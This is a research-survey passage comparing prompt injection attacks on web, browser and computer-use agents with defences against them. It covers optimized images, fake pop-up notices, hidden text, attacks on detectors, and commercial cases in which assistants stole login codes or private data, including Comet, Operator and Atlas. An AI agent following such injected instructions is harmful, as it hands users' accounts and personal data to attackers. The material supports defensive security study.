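Attackers who don't know the framework can use coordinates for both kinds of agent. Giving Set-of-Mark agents coordinates instead of a tag number lowered the attack success rate by only 4.3 points on OSWorld and 12.8 points on VisualWebArena. But the attacker must still know where the pop-up will appear on the screen.

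### The same notices for browser-use and computer-use agents

Zhang and colleagues tested AdaptiveVPI's ordinary-looking notices on a browser-use agent and a computer-use agent. Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B and had the same tasks. The researchers had not tuned the notices to either agent.

The overall Compromise rates were close, at 89.3% for the browser-use agent and 92.0% for the computer-use agent, but the attacks failed at different points. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages:

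| Outcome without a defence | Browser-use | Computer-use |
|---|---|---|
| Requested the harmful download | 180 of 180 | 161 of 180 |
| Never reached the sign-in or permission page | 0 of 360 | 24 of 360 |
| Reached that page but didn't complete the action | 58 of 360 | 0 of 360 |
| Completed the harmful action on that page | 302 of 360 | 336 of 360 |

The computer-use agent sometimes failed to reach the attacker's page, but it always completed the attack once it got there, which the browser-use agent did not. The browser-use agent would therefore rank as more vulnerable if only clicks were counted, but less vulnerable if completed sign-ins and permissions were counted.

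Zhang and colleagues warn that these differences can't be attributed to the interface alone, because the screen size and the layout of the sign-in page also differed. The browser-use agent was also limited to eight steps per run, while the computer-use agent had 12 but had to stop if it repeated an action four times in a row.

The similar totals make sense because both agents could read the notice's text in the screenshot, and the notice had one obvious button. The browser-use agent's list of elements didn't show where the button led. Access to a page's HTML helps the model notice a suspicious link only if the framework passes on the link's address.

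The re-test of VPI-Bench's more explicit pop-ups shows a larger apparent difference, but this gap doesn't measure how much the framework matters because the two rates were measured differently. The computer-use agent clicked the pop-up in 71.8% of cases, based on its first click on one screenshot. The browser-use agent's 98.8% rate of attempts comes from a language model's judgment of whole runs.

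### New photos for each framework

Han and colleagues compared WebMirage with three earlier attacks on four agent configurations. Both VisualWebArena configurations included a screenshot and captions from a separate model.

| Attack | SeeAct | WebVoyager | VisualWebArena, accessibility tree | VisualWebArena, Set-of-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebMirage | 90.0% | 85.4% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| Chameleon | 16.7% | 17.9% | 18.4% | 16.6% |
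| VWA-adv's image attack | 14.5% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| EIA, adapted | 6.2% | 5.0% | 9.6% | 4.8% |

SeeAct and WebVoyager were tested on the same 1,710 tasks with the same five backbones, so their results are reasonably comparable. WebMirage's success rate was 4.6 points higher on SeeAct than on WebVoyager. The VisualWebArena configurations all used a different set of tasks and a different backbone, CogVLM, and WebMirage's success rates on them differed by only 0.4 points. Comparing SeeAct with VisualWebArena would mix the effect of the framework with the effects of the model, the websites and the tasks.

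These results show that the method can be adapted to each framework, but they don't show that a finished photo works in more than one. Han and colleagues report separate training lengths and target answers for the four configurations. Optimization took an average of 500 epochs for SeeAct and 750 for WebVoyager. The part of the answer that controls the browser averaged 16 tokens in SeeAct and six in WebVoyager.

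An attacker who re-optimizes a photo in this way needs both the backbone model's weights and the new framework's source code. Without the code, the attacker would have to guess the prompt, the element labels and the answer format.

The seller also has a practical problem if the same listing attracts users of both agents, since both will normally see the same thumbnail. The seller could try to optimize one photo for both frameworks by minimizing an average such as

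L_both(δ) = ½ L_SeeAct(δ) + ½ L_WebVoyager(δ)

where δ is the change to the photo and each loss uses that framework's prompt, labels and answer format. Han and colleagues didn't test this. The two goals might compete for the same small range of pixel changes, but a photo that made the model prefer the product itself could serve both.

There is some evidence that the photos still work when the prompt changes. Han and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 paraphrases of each user request, and WebMirage's average success rate fell only from 94.1% to 89.8%. However, they didn't change the framework's own instructions, the labels or the answer format, so changing the framework would be a much harder test. They also left out agents that click by screen coordinates, so their results don't cover computer-use agents.

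VWA-adv's caption attack can't work on SeeAct or WebVoyager because they have no separate captioning model. For those two agents, Han and colleagues instead attacked the backbone model's written explanation. The 14.5% and 15.6% figures come from this substitute attack, so they don't measure how well the caption attack transfers.

### Why EIA did so badly in the re-test

EIA's best result in the original paper was 70%, but it reached only 4.8–9.6% in the tests by Han and colleagues. The change of framework can't be the main explanation for the drop, because EIA reached only 6.2% in their tests on SeeAct, the framework used in the original paper.

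Han and colleagues had to change EIA to compare it with attacks on product choice:

| | Original theft of a single item | Original theft of the whole request | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | type a personal detail into a fake field | type the user's request into a fake field | click the attacker's item |
| Wording | ordinary guidance for filling in a form | urgent alert in capital letters | urgent alert in capital letters |
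| Location of the text | an added or copied field | an added or copied field | text belonging to an existing item |
| Agent's normal next action | type the same detail into the real field | type one detail into the real field | choose another item |
| Backbones | GPT-4V and two LLaVA models | GPT-4V and two LLaVA models | six open models |
| Best success rate | 70% | 16%, with faintly visible text | 9.6% |

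The change in wording may matter most. Han and colleagues adapted the alert that Liao and colleagues wrote to steal the whole request, not the less conspicuous guidance that collected single items. That alert also did poorly in the original tests, especially on open models, so the result of 4.8–9.6% is unsurprising.

The re-test also removed the original attack's main advantage, which was that it only had to redirect text the agent was already about to type. In the re-test, the agent had chosen another product or tutor on the clean page, so the injected text had to change that choice.

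The alert text seems to have attracted a few stray clicks but rarely changed the agent's choice between relevant items. In all four configurations, the agent chose the EIA item slightly or considerably more often when it was irrelevant to the current step (5.1–12.3% of cases) than when the attack was supposed to work (4.8–9.6%). These rates come from different steps, so the comparison isn't exact.

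Han and colleagues had good reasons to give all the attacks the same goal, and their results show that this version of EIA is a weak way to sell a product. But the results don't show whether EIA's hidden fields can still collect an email address in WebVoyager. A direct test would put the original field on the same form in both frameworks, with the same backbone, and check whether each framework includes the field among the elements the model can choose.

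### Planners, evaluators and memory

Many frameworks do more than pass a page to a model and carry out its answer. Some explore several courses of action, or have a model evaluate the agent's work before it continues. The evaluating model could detect that the agent is no longer doing the user's task, but if it reads the same page, the attacker can try to mislead it as well.

AdInject included one agent of this kind, R-MCTS, which searches through a tree of possible actions. With GPT-4o, the basic agent clicked the injected ad in 93.5% of tasks, while R-MCTS clicked it in 76.1% of search paths. The lower figure doesn't show that the search made the agent safer, because the two percentages measure different things.

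Suppose R-MCTS explores ten paths for each task and clicks the advertisement in eight of them. The attack succeeds on 80% of paths, but the agent has clicked the advertisement in every task. On a live website, each of those clicks could open the attacker's page, even if the agent later rejects the path. Counting by task for both agents could therefore reverse their ranking.

Wu and colleagues, who created VWA-adv, examined added components more directly by representing an agent as a graph and tracking how an attacker's influence passes from one component to the next. One agent used an evaluator to judge an attempt and tried again if necessary. Another used a value function, which scores possible states to guide a search. When the attack also compromised these components, its success rate rose by about 15% for the agent with the evaluator and 20% for the one with the value function.

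These increases are relative, so an attack that succeeded 30% of the time would rise to 34.5% or 36%. The effect is modest, but it suggests that more checking doesn't automatically make an agent safer. An attack can mislead an evaluator into approving the attacker's result, or a value function into directing the search toward it.

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, studied how a framework affects whether a model follows harmful requests from the user, such as a request for a phishing email to obtain someone's personal information. They compared ordinary chatbots with web agents built on OpenHands, an open agent platform. The requests also included text meant to overcome the model's safety training. The chatbots followed 0% of the requests and the web agents followed 46.6%, although both used models with the same safety training.

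Chiang and colleagues added and removed parts of the framework to look for the cause, and graded the responses on a five-level scale instead of counting only success and failure. They identify three differences that make the agent more vulnerable:

- The framework puts the user's goal in the system prompt, which in a chatbot usually contains only general instructions. Some frameworks also paraphrase the goal, which can make a harmful request sound milder.
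- The model chooses one action at a time from a fixed list. Filling in an email's subject line looks harmless if the model doesn't consider the purpose of the whole email.
- The model receives a growing history of pages and actions, which may lead it to change its approach and attempt something it would have refused at the start.

Chiang and colleagues tested a malicious user rather than a malicious page, so some of the causes may not carry over to injection attacks, where the user is honest. Putting the user's goal in the system prompt could even help against an injection by separating the goal from text on the page. Choosing one action at a time seems more likely to be a problem in both cases, since a click on "Continue" looks harmless on its own.

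Chiang and colleagues also suspect that agents sometimes recognize a test website as fake and become more willing to take risks there. The framework could affect this by changing what the agent sees. TRAP's agents always received the page's web address, which can reveal that a site is a copy, while an agent that receives only a picture of the page has fewer clues. Two frameworks could therefore have different attack success rates on a test site even if they were equally vulnerable on the real one.

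## Defences tested against these attacks

The developer of a web agent can try to stop an attack at several points: in the instructions the agent receives, in the page before the agent reads it, or just before the browser carries out an action. Each defence uses only some of the available information, which leaves certain attacks outside its view:

| Defence | What it relies on | What it is likely to miss |
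|---|---|---|
| Warnings and examples in the prompt | the backbone's own judgment of the page | text that looks like ordinary guidance |
| Image filters | the pixels of each picture | hidden text and visible notices |
| Text detectors | the page's text or HTML | altered photos |
| Screenshot detectors | the page as a person would see it | hidden text and harmful link addresses |
| Action checks | the user's task and the proposed action | harmful actions that seem to fit the task |

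### Warnings and examples in the prompt

The simplest defence is a warning in the agent's prompt. The original EIA experiments tested three versions, each telling SeeAct to watch for prompt injection and avoid anything not normally found on a website. EIA's success rate barely changed. The sentence it injects looks like ordinary help with a form, so the model may not connect it with the warning.

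AdvWeb also survived three prompt defences on Gemini 1.5. One puts random characters around the user's request to set it apart from other text, and another warns about injections. The third, called a sandwich defence, places the request between two similar prompts. The attack's success rates were:

| Defence | Mean of all four kinds of site | Finance | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
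| Warning | 88.8% | 57.2% | 98.0% |
| Random characters | 89.8% | 61.6% | 97.6% |
| Sandwich | 89.8% | 65.6% | 93.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the finance sites. On housing and cooking sites, the attack succeeded every time, with or without a defence. In the tests on GPT-4V, AdvWeb's finance texts were also the most likely to fail when moved within the HTML, so they may depend more on exact conditions than its texts for other sites.

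Zhang and colleagues tested warnings from three earlier papers against AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups, which look like ordinary security checks, sign-in prompts and permission requests. None of the warnings lowered the Compromise rate, the share of runs in which the agent completes the harmful action. On the browser-use agent, the rate was 89.3% without a warning and 89.4–93.7% with one. On the computer-use agent, it was 92.0% without a warning and 96.5–98.7% with one.

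*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) replaces the general warning with a few worked examples in the agent's conversation history. The examples show a model identifying risky elements before it plans its next action, and the defence works better in this order. According to Zhang and colleagues, it reduced the success of both pop-up attacks and EIA in the original experiments.

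In their own tests, four such examples lowered the computer-use agent's Compromise rate from 92.0% to 36.9% but left the browser-use agent's at 90.9%. The computer-use agent dismissed requests to allow notifications or add a browser extension, which resemble the examples. The defence may therefore need an example for each kind of trick.

A low rate can also make the examples look more effective than they are. On 52 VPI-Bench pages that had a download button, the computer-use agent's first click was never on the button, so the Compromise rate was 0%. But on 18 of those pages, it first clicked somewhere else in the attacker's pop-up, so it hadn't clearly recognized the attack.

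### Filtering the page and its images

A framework could remove suspicious content before the model receives the page. Two obvious filters would work poorly against EIA. A keyword filter would have to block phrases that real forms use, and a filter for fully transparent elements would also delete buttons and menus that a site fades in later. The EIA paper raises both problems but doesn't measure how often they would occur.

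For altered photos, Han and colleagues measured both the benefit and the cost. They applied each filter to every product image on the page, including the WebMirage photo:

| Filter | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| JPEG compression (quality 75) | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Slight blur | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 81.4% | 90.2% |
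| Random noise, up to 16/255 | 45.7% | 58.5% |

Accuracy starts at 100% because the test includes only tasks the agent completed on the clean page. Slight blur is the only filter here that doesn't reduce accuracy, but it stops only about one attack in ten. The strongest noise halves the attack's success rate but makes the agent fail more than 40% of the tasks it could do before.

The JPEG result also suggests that if a shopping site recompressed a seller's photo at this quality setting, roughly four in five of the successful attacks would still work.

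### Detectors that inspect the page

VirusTotal, a widely used malware-scanning service, flagged none of the EIA pages. Ordinary security software looks for malicious code and known threats, and an EIA page may contain neither. The persuasive sentence is plain language, and the script the attack needs to send the typed data to another server is similar to scripts on legitimate sites.

Researchers have built detectors for prompt injection, but those that read only text cannot detect an altered photo. WebSentinel, a text-only detector, lowered the success rate of the photo-based attack WebMirage only from 91.9% to 86.5%. Han and colleagues also tested a consistency check, in which a separate model captions each image and the caption is compared with the agent's own interpretation. The attack still succeeded in 90.5% of cases. The check can miss the attack because an altered photo of a guitar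 can still look like a guitar to both models while making the agent choose that guitar over the others.

Screenshot detectors have the opposite weakness. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, combine two checks that need only the rendered page. One is a measure of visual complexity. If g is the strength of the change in brightness at a pixel, the detector calculates its variance over the whole screenshot:

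φ = mean(g²) − mean(g)²

The detector raises an alarm if φ is below 4,450, a threshold meant to limit false alarms to about 5%. The idea is that injected content tends to make a page smoother. Suppose g is 250 at the edges of letters and pictures and 0 everywhere else. If edges cover 10% of the page, φ is 6,250 − 625 = 5,625, and the page passes. If they cover 5%, φ is about 2,970, and the detector raises an alarm.

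The other check extracts text from the screenshot and searches it for phrases meant to make an agent act, such as requests for a password or invitations to follow a link. SnapGuard also inverts the near-white areas of the image and extracts the text again, which can reveal faint text.

SnapGuard detected an average of 66% of attacks across eight sets. It found 80% of the EIA screenshots and 82% of VPI-Bench's browser-use attacks, but only 13% of one set of altered images from VWA-adv. GPT-4o, prompted as a detector, found 92% of WASP's attacks but none of WebInject's, whose altered pixels contain no readable instruction.

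SnapGuard takes 1.8 seconds per image and needs no GPU. A bigger obstacle is that it flags 14% of harmless screenshots as attacks. If errors on different pages were independent, a task with ten harmless pages would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure is probably lower because pages within a task tend to look alike, but still high for an agent meant to work unattended.

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to detect attacks in both hidden text and visible content. Their detector receives the screenshot, the HTML and the user's task, and runs alongside the agent so that it adds no delay. They trained two small models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, on about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless. For each attack they inserted into a page, they also created a harmless message of the same kind, so that the models wouldn't learn to flag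 every pop-up.

A web page can also contain text aimed at the detector, for example to make it report that everything is safe. Such text in the HTML lowered the smaller model's detection rate on EIA to 35.2% before the model was trained to resist it. After this training, both models detected every attack in all tests of this kind. In the last stage of training, another model kept writing new attacks, and WARD learned from those it had missed.

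The finished models detected all of the attacks from EIA, WASP, VPI-Bench and the pop-ups that named the task. They raised false alarms on about 0.26% of steps when a GPT-4o agent carried out ordinary WebArena tasks.

Most of the attacks in these tests may be fairly easy to recognize, since GPT-5.4, without WARD's training, detected every EIA and WASP attack and 85.0% of those from VPI-Bench.

### Checking each action before it happens

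An action check tests whether the agent's next step serves the user, rather than whether the page contains an attack. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents one such check, DeAction. It receives the user's task, the current screenshot, a summary of earlier steps and the agent's proposed action.

DeAction first uses a language model to approve actions that are clearly part of the task, such as opening an email program to send an email. For other actions, the model checks the screen for injected instructions, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and judges whether they fit the task. If they don't, DeAction sends the agent an explanation of the problem and prompts it for another action. In the main experiments, it allowed up to three corrections.

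Ning and colleagues tested it against RedTeamCUA's injected posts, messages and files:

| Agent | Attack success | Attack success with DeAction | User's tasks completed under attack | Completed with DeAction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 6% | 44% | 76% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% | 4% | 82% | 84% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% | 2% | 48% | 60% |

Judging from the percentages, each agent was tested on about 50 cases, so the 2% is probably a single successful attack. A warning in OpenCUA's prompt lowered its attack success rate only to 24%.

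The agents also completed more of the users' tasks, partly because DeAction let them correct flagged actions and return to the original request instead of ending the run. After an action was flagged, the agent eventually proposed an acceptable one 78% of the time. On harmless OSWorld tasks, the success rate changed little, falling by 2.2 points for Claude and rising by 4.7 for OpenAI's agent. DeAction's checks took about seven seconds per step, a quarter of the total time.

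An action check can't easily stop an attack whose result resembles what the user wanted. WebGuard, which judges the risk of each proposed action, had no effect on WebMirage, because clicking on a guitar is a normal step when the user wants to buy one. EIA's mirrored fields could cause the same problem, since the agent types the right name but in the wrong field. A check should have a better chance against AdvWeb, where the agent types a different company from the one the user requested, but the tests of DeAction and WebGuard described here didn't include that attack.

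### The same defences against ordinary notices

Zhang and colleagues tested WARD, SnapGuard, DeAction and the in-context examples on the same two sets of pop-ups. VPI-Bench's pop-ups openly state the attacker's task, unlike AdaptiveVPI's routine notices. The Compromise rates were:

| Defence | Explicit pop-ups, browser-use | Ordinary notices, browser-use | Ordinary notices, computer-use |
|---|---|---|---|
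| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| WARD (2 billion parameters) | 0.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| SnapGuard | 0.0% | 15.9% | 24.3% |
| DeAction | 0.0% | 70.4% | 60.9% |
| In-context examples | 36.3% | 90.9% | 36.9% |

WARD's two results are consistent with its developers' own results. It recognizes explicit attacks extremely well, but almost everything in AdaptiveVPI's notices could appear on an honest website. WARD's training may even have taught it to let these notices through, because its harmless examples included ordinary pop-ups and alerts.

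SnapGuard did much better, but nearly all its alarms came from its complexity measure, mostly for reasons unrelated to the attack. Screenshots from the browser-use agent had plain borders that pushed most of the attack pages below the alarm threshold. On the computer-use agent, the alarm usually came only after the agent had clicked the notice and reached the sparse page that followed. A genuine sign-in page can be just as sparse, and a fake one with more pictures might not trigger an alarm.

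DeAction blocked clicks on requests for notifications and browser extensions, which have little to do with finding a hotel or a television. Security checks and sign-in prompts are harder to reject because an agent may have to deal with them to continue. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that well-disguised instructions can get past DeAction.

DeAction's weaker results have other causes besides the test pages. In their main experiments with live agents, Ning and colleagues used GPT-5.1 Instant as the checking model, while Zhang and colleagues used the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang and colleagues also applied DeAction to recordings of undefended runs and ended each run at the first blocked action, so the agent never received a correction. But the small model still stopped every explicit attack on the browser-use agent, which suggests that the ordinary wording accounts for much of the difference.

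Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms on each website's clean page and on a version with a cookie banner, in 60 runs per agent. WARD and SnapGuard raised none. DeAction stopped 43 of the 60 browser-use runs and five of the 60 computer-use runs.

On the browser-use agent, DeAction stopped 72% of harmless runs but lowered the Compromise rate by only 19 percentage points. This may be partly because an attack can succeed with one or two clicks, while a harmless run can last eight steps, which gives DeAction more chances to raise a false alarm. The pages were also static screenshots, so the agent may have tried some odd actions when nothing responded. In DeAction's original design, a false alarm would often add only a few seconds, because the agent could propose another action.

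The average Compromise rate across all the defences rose from about 80% to 92% on both types of agent when attackers knew how each defence worked.

### Retraining a detector on the attack

The natural response to WARD's failure is to show it the attacks it missed. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger WARD model on their own attack pages, and the Compromise rate fell to 0% on both agents. They then replaced the attackers' notices with legitimate ones and removed the harmful destinations:

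| False alarms on harmless pop-ups | WARD | Retrained WARD |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveVPI pages, computer-use | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| AdaptiveVPI pages, browser-use | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| VPI-Bench pages, computer-use | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| VPI-Bench pages, browser-use | 0.0% | 42.1% |

The retrained model seems to have learned to treat pop-ups in general as suspicious. Real and fake sign-in notices can look identical, and training on appearance can't separate those that do. The detector would need other evidence, such as where the button leads.

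Most pop-ups on the web are harmless, so a detector with a high false-positive rate would raise mostly false alarms. If 10 of every 1,000 pop-ups were attacks, a detector that caught all 10 and wrongly flagged 38.9% of the other 990 would raise 395 alarms, 385 of them false. Users would probably start to ignore the alarms or turn the detector off.

### Changing how the framework works

A developer can remove something the attack depends on instead of judging pages or actions. WebMirage's photos have to make the model answer with the label of the attacker's product, so Han and colleagues replaced SeeAct's short labels, such as "A", with random six-character codes that changed at every step. The attacker can't train on all of the almost 17 million possible codes.

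Across 630 shopping tasks and five backbones, the attack success rate fell from 93.8% to 11.7%. But accuracy on clean pages fell from 100% to 15.9%:

| Backbone | Attack success with random labels | Clean accuracy with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 13.4% | 16.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | 17.7% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 10.2% | 17.5% |

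The models mostly failed to select the right product even without an attack, so the low attack success rate may be weak evidence of security. With two of the backbones, the attack succeeded slightly more often than the agent chose the right product on a clean page.

Han and colleagues suggest training models to use random labels, which might restore their accuracy, but they don't know whether the labels would still protect the models after that training. Random labels should stop the attack if the photo works by making the model favor certain letters. But if the photo makes the model prefer the product itself, a model that handles random labels well might give the product's new label.

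A framework can also restrict the agent's actions, regardless of how a page has influenced it. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes CSAgent, which prepares rules in advance by analyzing the commands, tools and apps an agent can use. For each request, the system extracts the user's intent, then checks each action against the rules for that situation. The evaluation covers command-line agents, tool-calling agents and Android apps, so it doesn't measure how many web tasks such rules would prevent an agent from completing.

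In the flight booking example from the first section, a rule could let the agent type the user's email address only on the airline's own site. This would stop the agent from entering it on a fake sign-in page on another site, even if the agent believed the notice that led there. The rule wouldn't protect against an injected field on the airline's own form. It could also stop a legitimate booking if the airline sends customers to a separate company to pay, unless the rule already allowed that company's site.

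## Browser agents in public use

Most of the attacks in the earlier sections targeted agents that researchers had set up, often with copied websites and invented users. A commercial browser agent works for a real person, who may be logged in to email, a bank and several shops. A successful attack on it can therefore do more damage than most of the experiments could measure. Such an attack may be harder to carry out, though, because developers add safeguards that outsiders can't inspect.

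Security researchers have published demonstrations of successful attacks on particular products, but these don't show how often the attacks would work. Some developers have published attack success rates, measured on tests they chose themselves.

### A Reddit comment that took over an account

Comet, a browser made by the search company Perplexity, has a built-in AI assistant. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe how a single Reddit comment misled the assistant in July 2025. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

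In their demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and asked Comet to summarize the page, where one comment contained hidden instructions. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the hidden instructions. It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail inbox and posted both as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account, with no action from the user beyond asking for the summary.

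A script couldn't have done this, because browsers normally prevent code on one site from reading a user's data on another, a rule called the same-origin policy. The agent got around the rule by using the browser as the user would. This attacker therefore gained far more from misleading an agent than EIA's attacker, who could use ordinary code to collect most of the data EIA targets.

Unlike most agents in WASP, Comet finished the attacker's task, a theft that took several steps on three websites. This shows that users can't rely on a product's lack of skill to protect them, though it isn't evidence of Comet's average behavior, because researchers publish the attempts that work.

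Perplexity released a first fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. On 13 August, the problem appeared solved. Brave published its findings a week later, then found in further tests that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

Chaikin and Sahib argue that the browser gave the assistant more power than the task required. A user who wants a summary of a Reddit discussion doesn't need an agent that can open their inbox. They recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and asking the user to confirm sensitive actions such as sending an email.

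### Faint text in a screenshot

Comet also lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, showed that text in a screenshot could mislead the assistant even when it was too faint for most people to notice. Comet apparently extracted the text and passed it to the model with the user's question. Chaikin and Sahib reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. Their timeline records no fix.

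The attack resembles Relaxed-EIA more than WebMirage or WebInject because the picture contains words that a model can read, so the attacker did not need access to the model's weights.

Another browser, Fellou, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible text as trusted input. Asking Fellou to open the attacker's website was enough to trigger the attack, because the browser immediately sent the page's content to its model. Removing hidden text from pages would not have stopped this attack.

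### Operator and a GitHub issue

Operator was an early agent that used a web browser on OpenAI's servers. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, a 2025 post by security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack that began with a GitHub issue. Strangers can post issues on most software projects, and developers might well ask an agent to read them.

Rehberger gave Operator a link to the issue or asked it to investigate it. The issue's text led Operator to a page he controlled, then to the account settings of another website where the user was logged in. Operator copied a private email address from the settings and typed it into his page. In a version using Booking.com, Operator leaked a home address and phone number.

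Operator already told users to watch its work on some sites, asked questions in the chat before certain actions, and sometimes paused until the user approved the next step. These safeguards often appeared when Operator was about to submit a form, but rarely when it was only typing. Rehberger's page could receive the data without a form being submitted, so a confirmation before the final click would come too late, as it would with EIA's script.

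The safeguards worked better against attempts to change the user's account, which generally failed because Operator asked for confirmation first. On one early attempt, Operator changed a GitHub status without asking, but Rehberger couldn't reproduce this.

He sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before publishing. The demonstrations kept working fairly reliably for around two weeks and then stopped, though he didn't know what OpenAI had changed. Rewritten attacks might still have worked. In his earlier tests, he had revised his text after Operator's monitor caught it, and the new versions often succeeded.

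### Anthropic's tests of Claude in a browser

Anthropic has published attack success rates for Claude as a browser agent. In tests of its browser extension that included Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. The rates below cover only attacks that the model actually encountered:

| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
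| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards made little difference, but the improved ones lowered the rate by 80–86%. They mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards was less vulnerable than the newer Opus 4.5 without them.

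Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a different test, which uses attacks from professional red-teamers in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always sees the attack, either in a screenshot or by reading the page. A program checks whether the injection succeeded. The agent runs in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product.

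| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, with thinking | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.8% | 60 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, with thinking | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, with thinking | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 4.30% | 15 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
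| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 1.01% | 7 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

"Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it acts. Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. It uses probes to check the content Claude receives for injected instructions and a classifier to block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is large, and the comparison is reasonable because both models were evaluated on the same test. Results from the two tables are not comparable, because Anthropic changed the environments, the attacker, the number of attempts and the product between them. The difference between Opus 4.5 (8.0%) and Opus 4.8 (31.5%) therefore doesn't show that Claude became about four times as vulnerable.

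Attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, which could reflect greater robustness or poor transfer of the attacks. Anthropic calls the test adaptive, but also describes the attacks as part of the environments and doesn't specify whether the red-teamers rewrote them for each model. If they developed most of the attacks on older models, some of Opus 5's advantage could come from poor transfer, which also limited AdvWeb's texts on Gemini.

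The results also depend on what the agent is doing. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts in the browser but only 0.82% in a separate test of computer use, where the model controls a desktop through its graphical interface. Sonnet 5 was much more robust than Mythos 5 in the browser but somewhat less robust on the desktop. The two tests used different attackers, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the interface alone, but a good result in one setting doesn't guarantee a good result in the other.

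### What zero successes in auto mode can prove

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode across 129 scenarios. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. That limit assumes the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, so a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

Anthropic says that Cowork always uses at least the probes, so no customer has an agent with the safeguards off. In its ordinary setting, without auto mode, Cowork uses the probes but not the classifier. The browser results omit that combination, but its attack success rate presumably lies between the two columns.

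The browser results also don't include how often auto mode interrupts harmless work. These interruptions could matter a great deal, as they did for the retrained WARD detector.

Anthropic's latest models seem to have kept or extended the improvement. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some settings. In October, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that the smaller, newly released Haiku 5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate benchmark, mostly in graphical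 computer use.

### How repeated attempts change the risk

A success rate per attempt can hide a few very weak spots. If each attempt on Opus 5 with thinking had an independent 3.7% chance in every scenario, ten attempts would succeed at least once in about 31% of scenarios:

1 − (1 − 0.037)¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

Attacks succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 test scenarios (8.5%). In those 11, more than 40% of attempts worked, for a total of roughly 48 successes.

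Repeated attempts can also uncover weaknesses that a short test misses. VentureBeat reports results for the older Claude Opus 4.6 in graphical computer use, with thinking enabled. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the share of attacks that had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

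Anthropic argues that its tests are harder than reality because a real attacker doesn't know the target system and risks discovery with each failed attempt. This is true of an attacker targeting one person, but an injected comment on a popular page may reach thousands of agents. If an attack works on 1.4% of visits, the lowest rate in the first table, and 10,000 agents read the page, a single comment would get about 140 of them to follow its instruction. Anthropic makes a similar point about scale when it explains why prompt injection is dangerous.

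### OpenAI, Google and Perplexity

OpenAI has described its testing in detail but given fewer numbers. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company looks for attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Before settling on an attack, this model can test a draft in a simulator, which returns the Atlas agent's reasoning and actions. The model then revises the draft and tries again.

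This gives OpenAI's attacker much more information than AdvWeb's, which learned only whether each text had worked. It also allows longer attacks, and OpenAI says its attacker can find harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one example, a malicious email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

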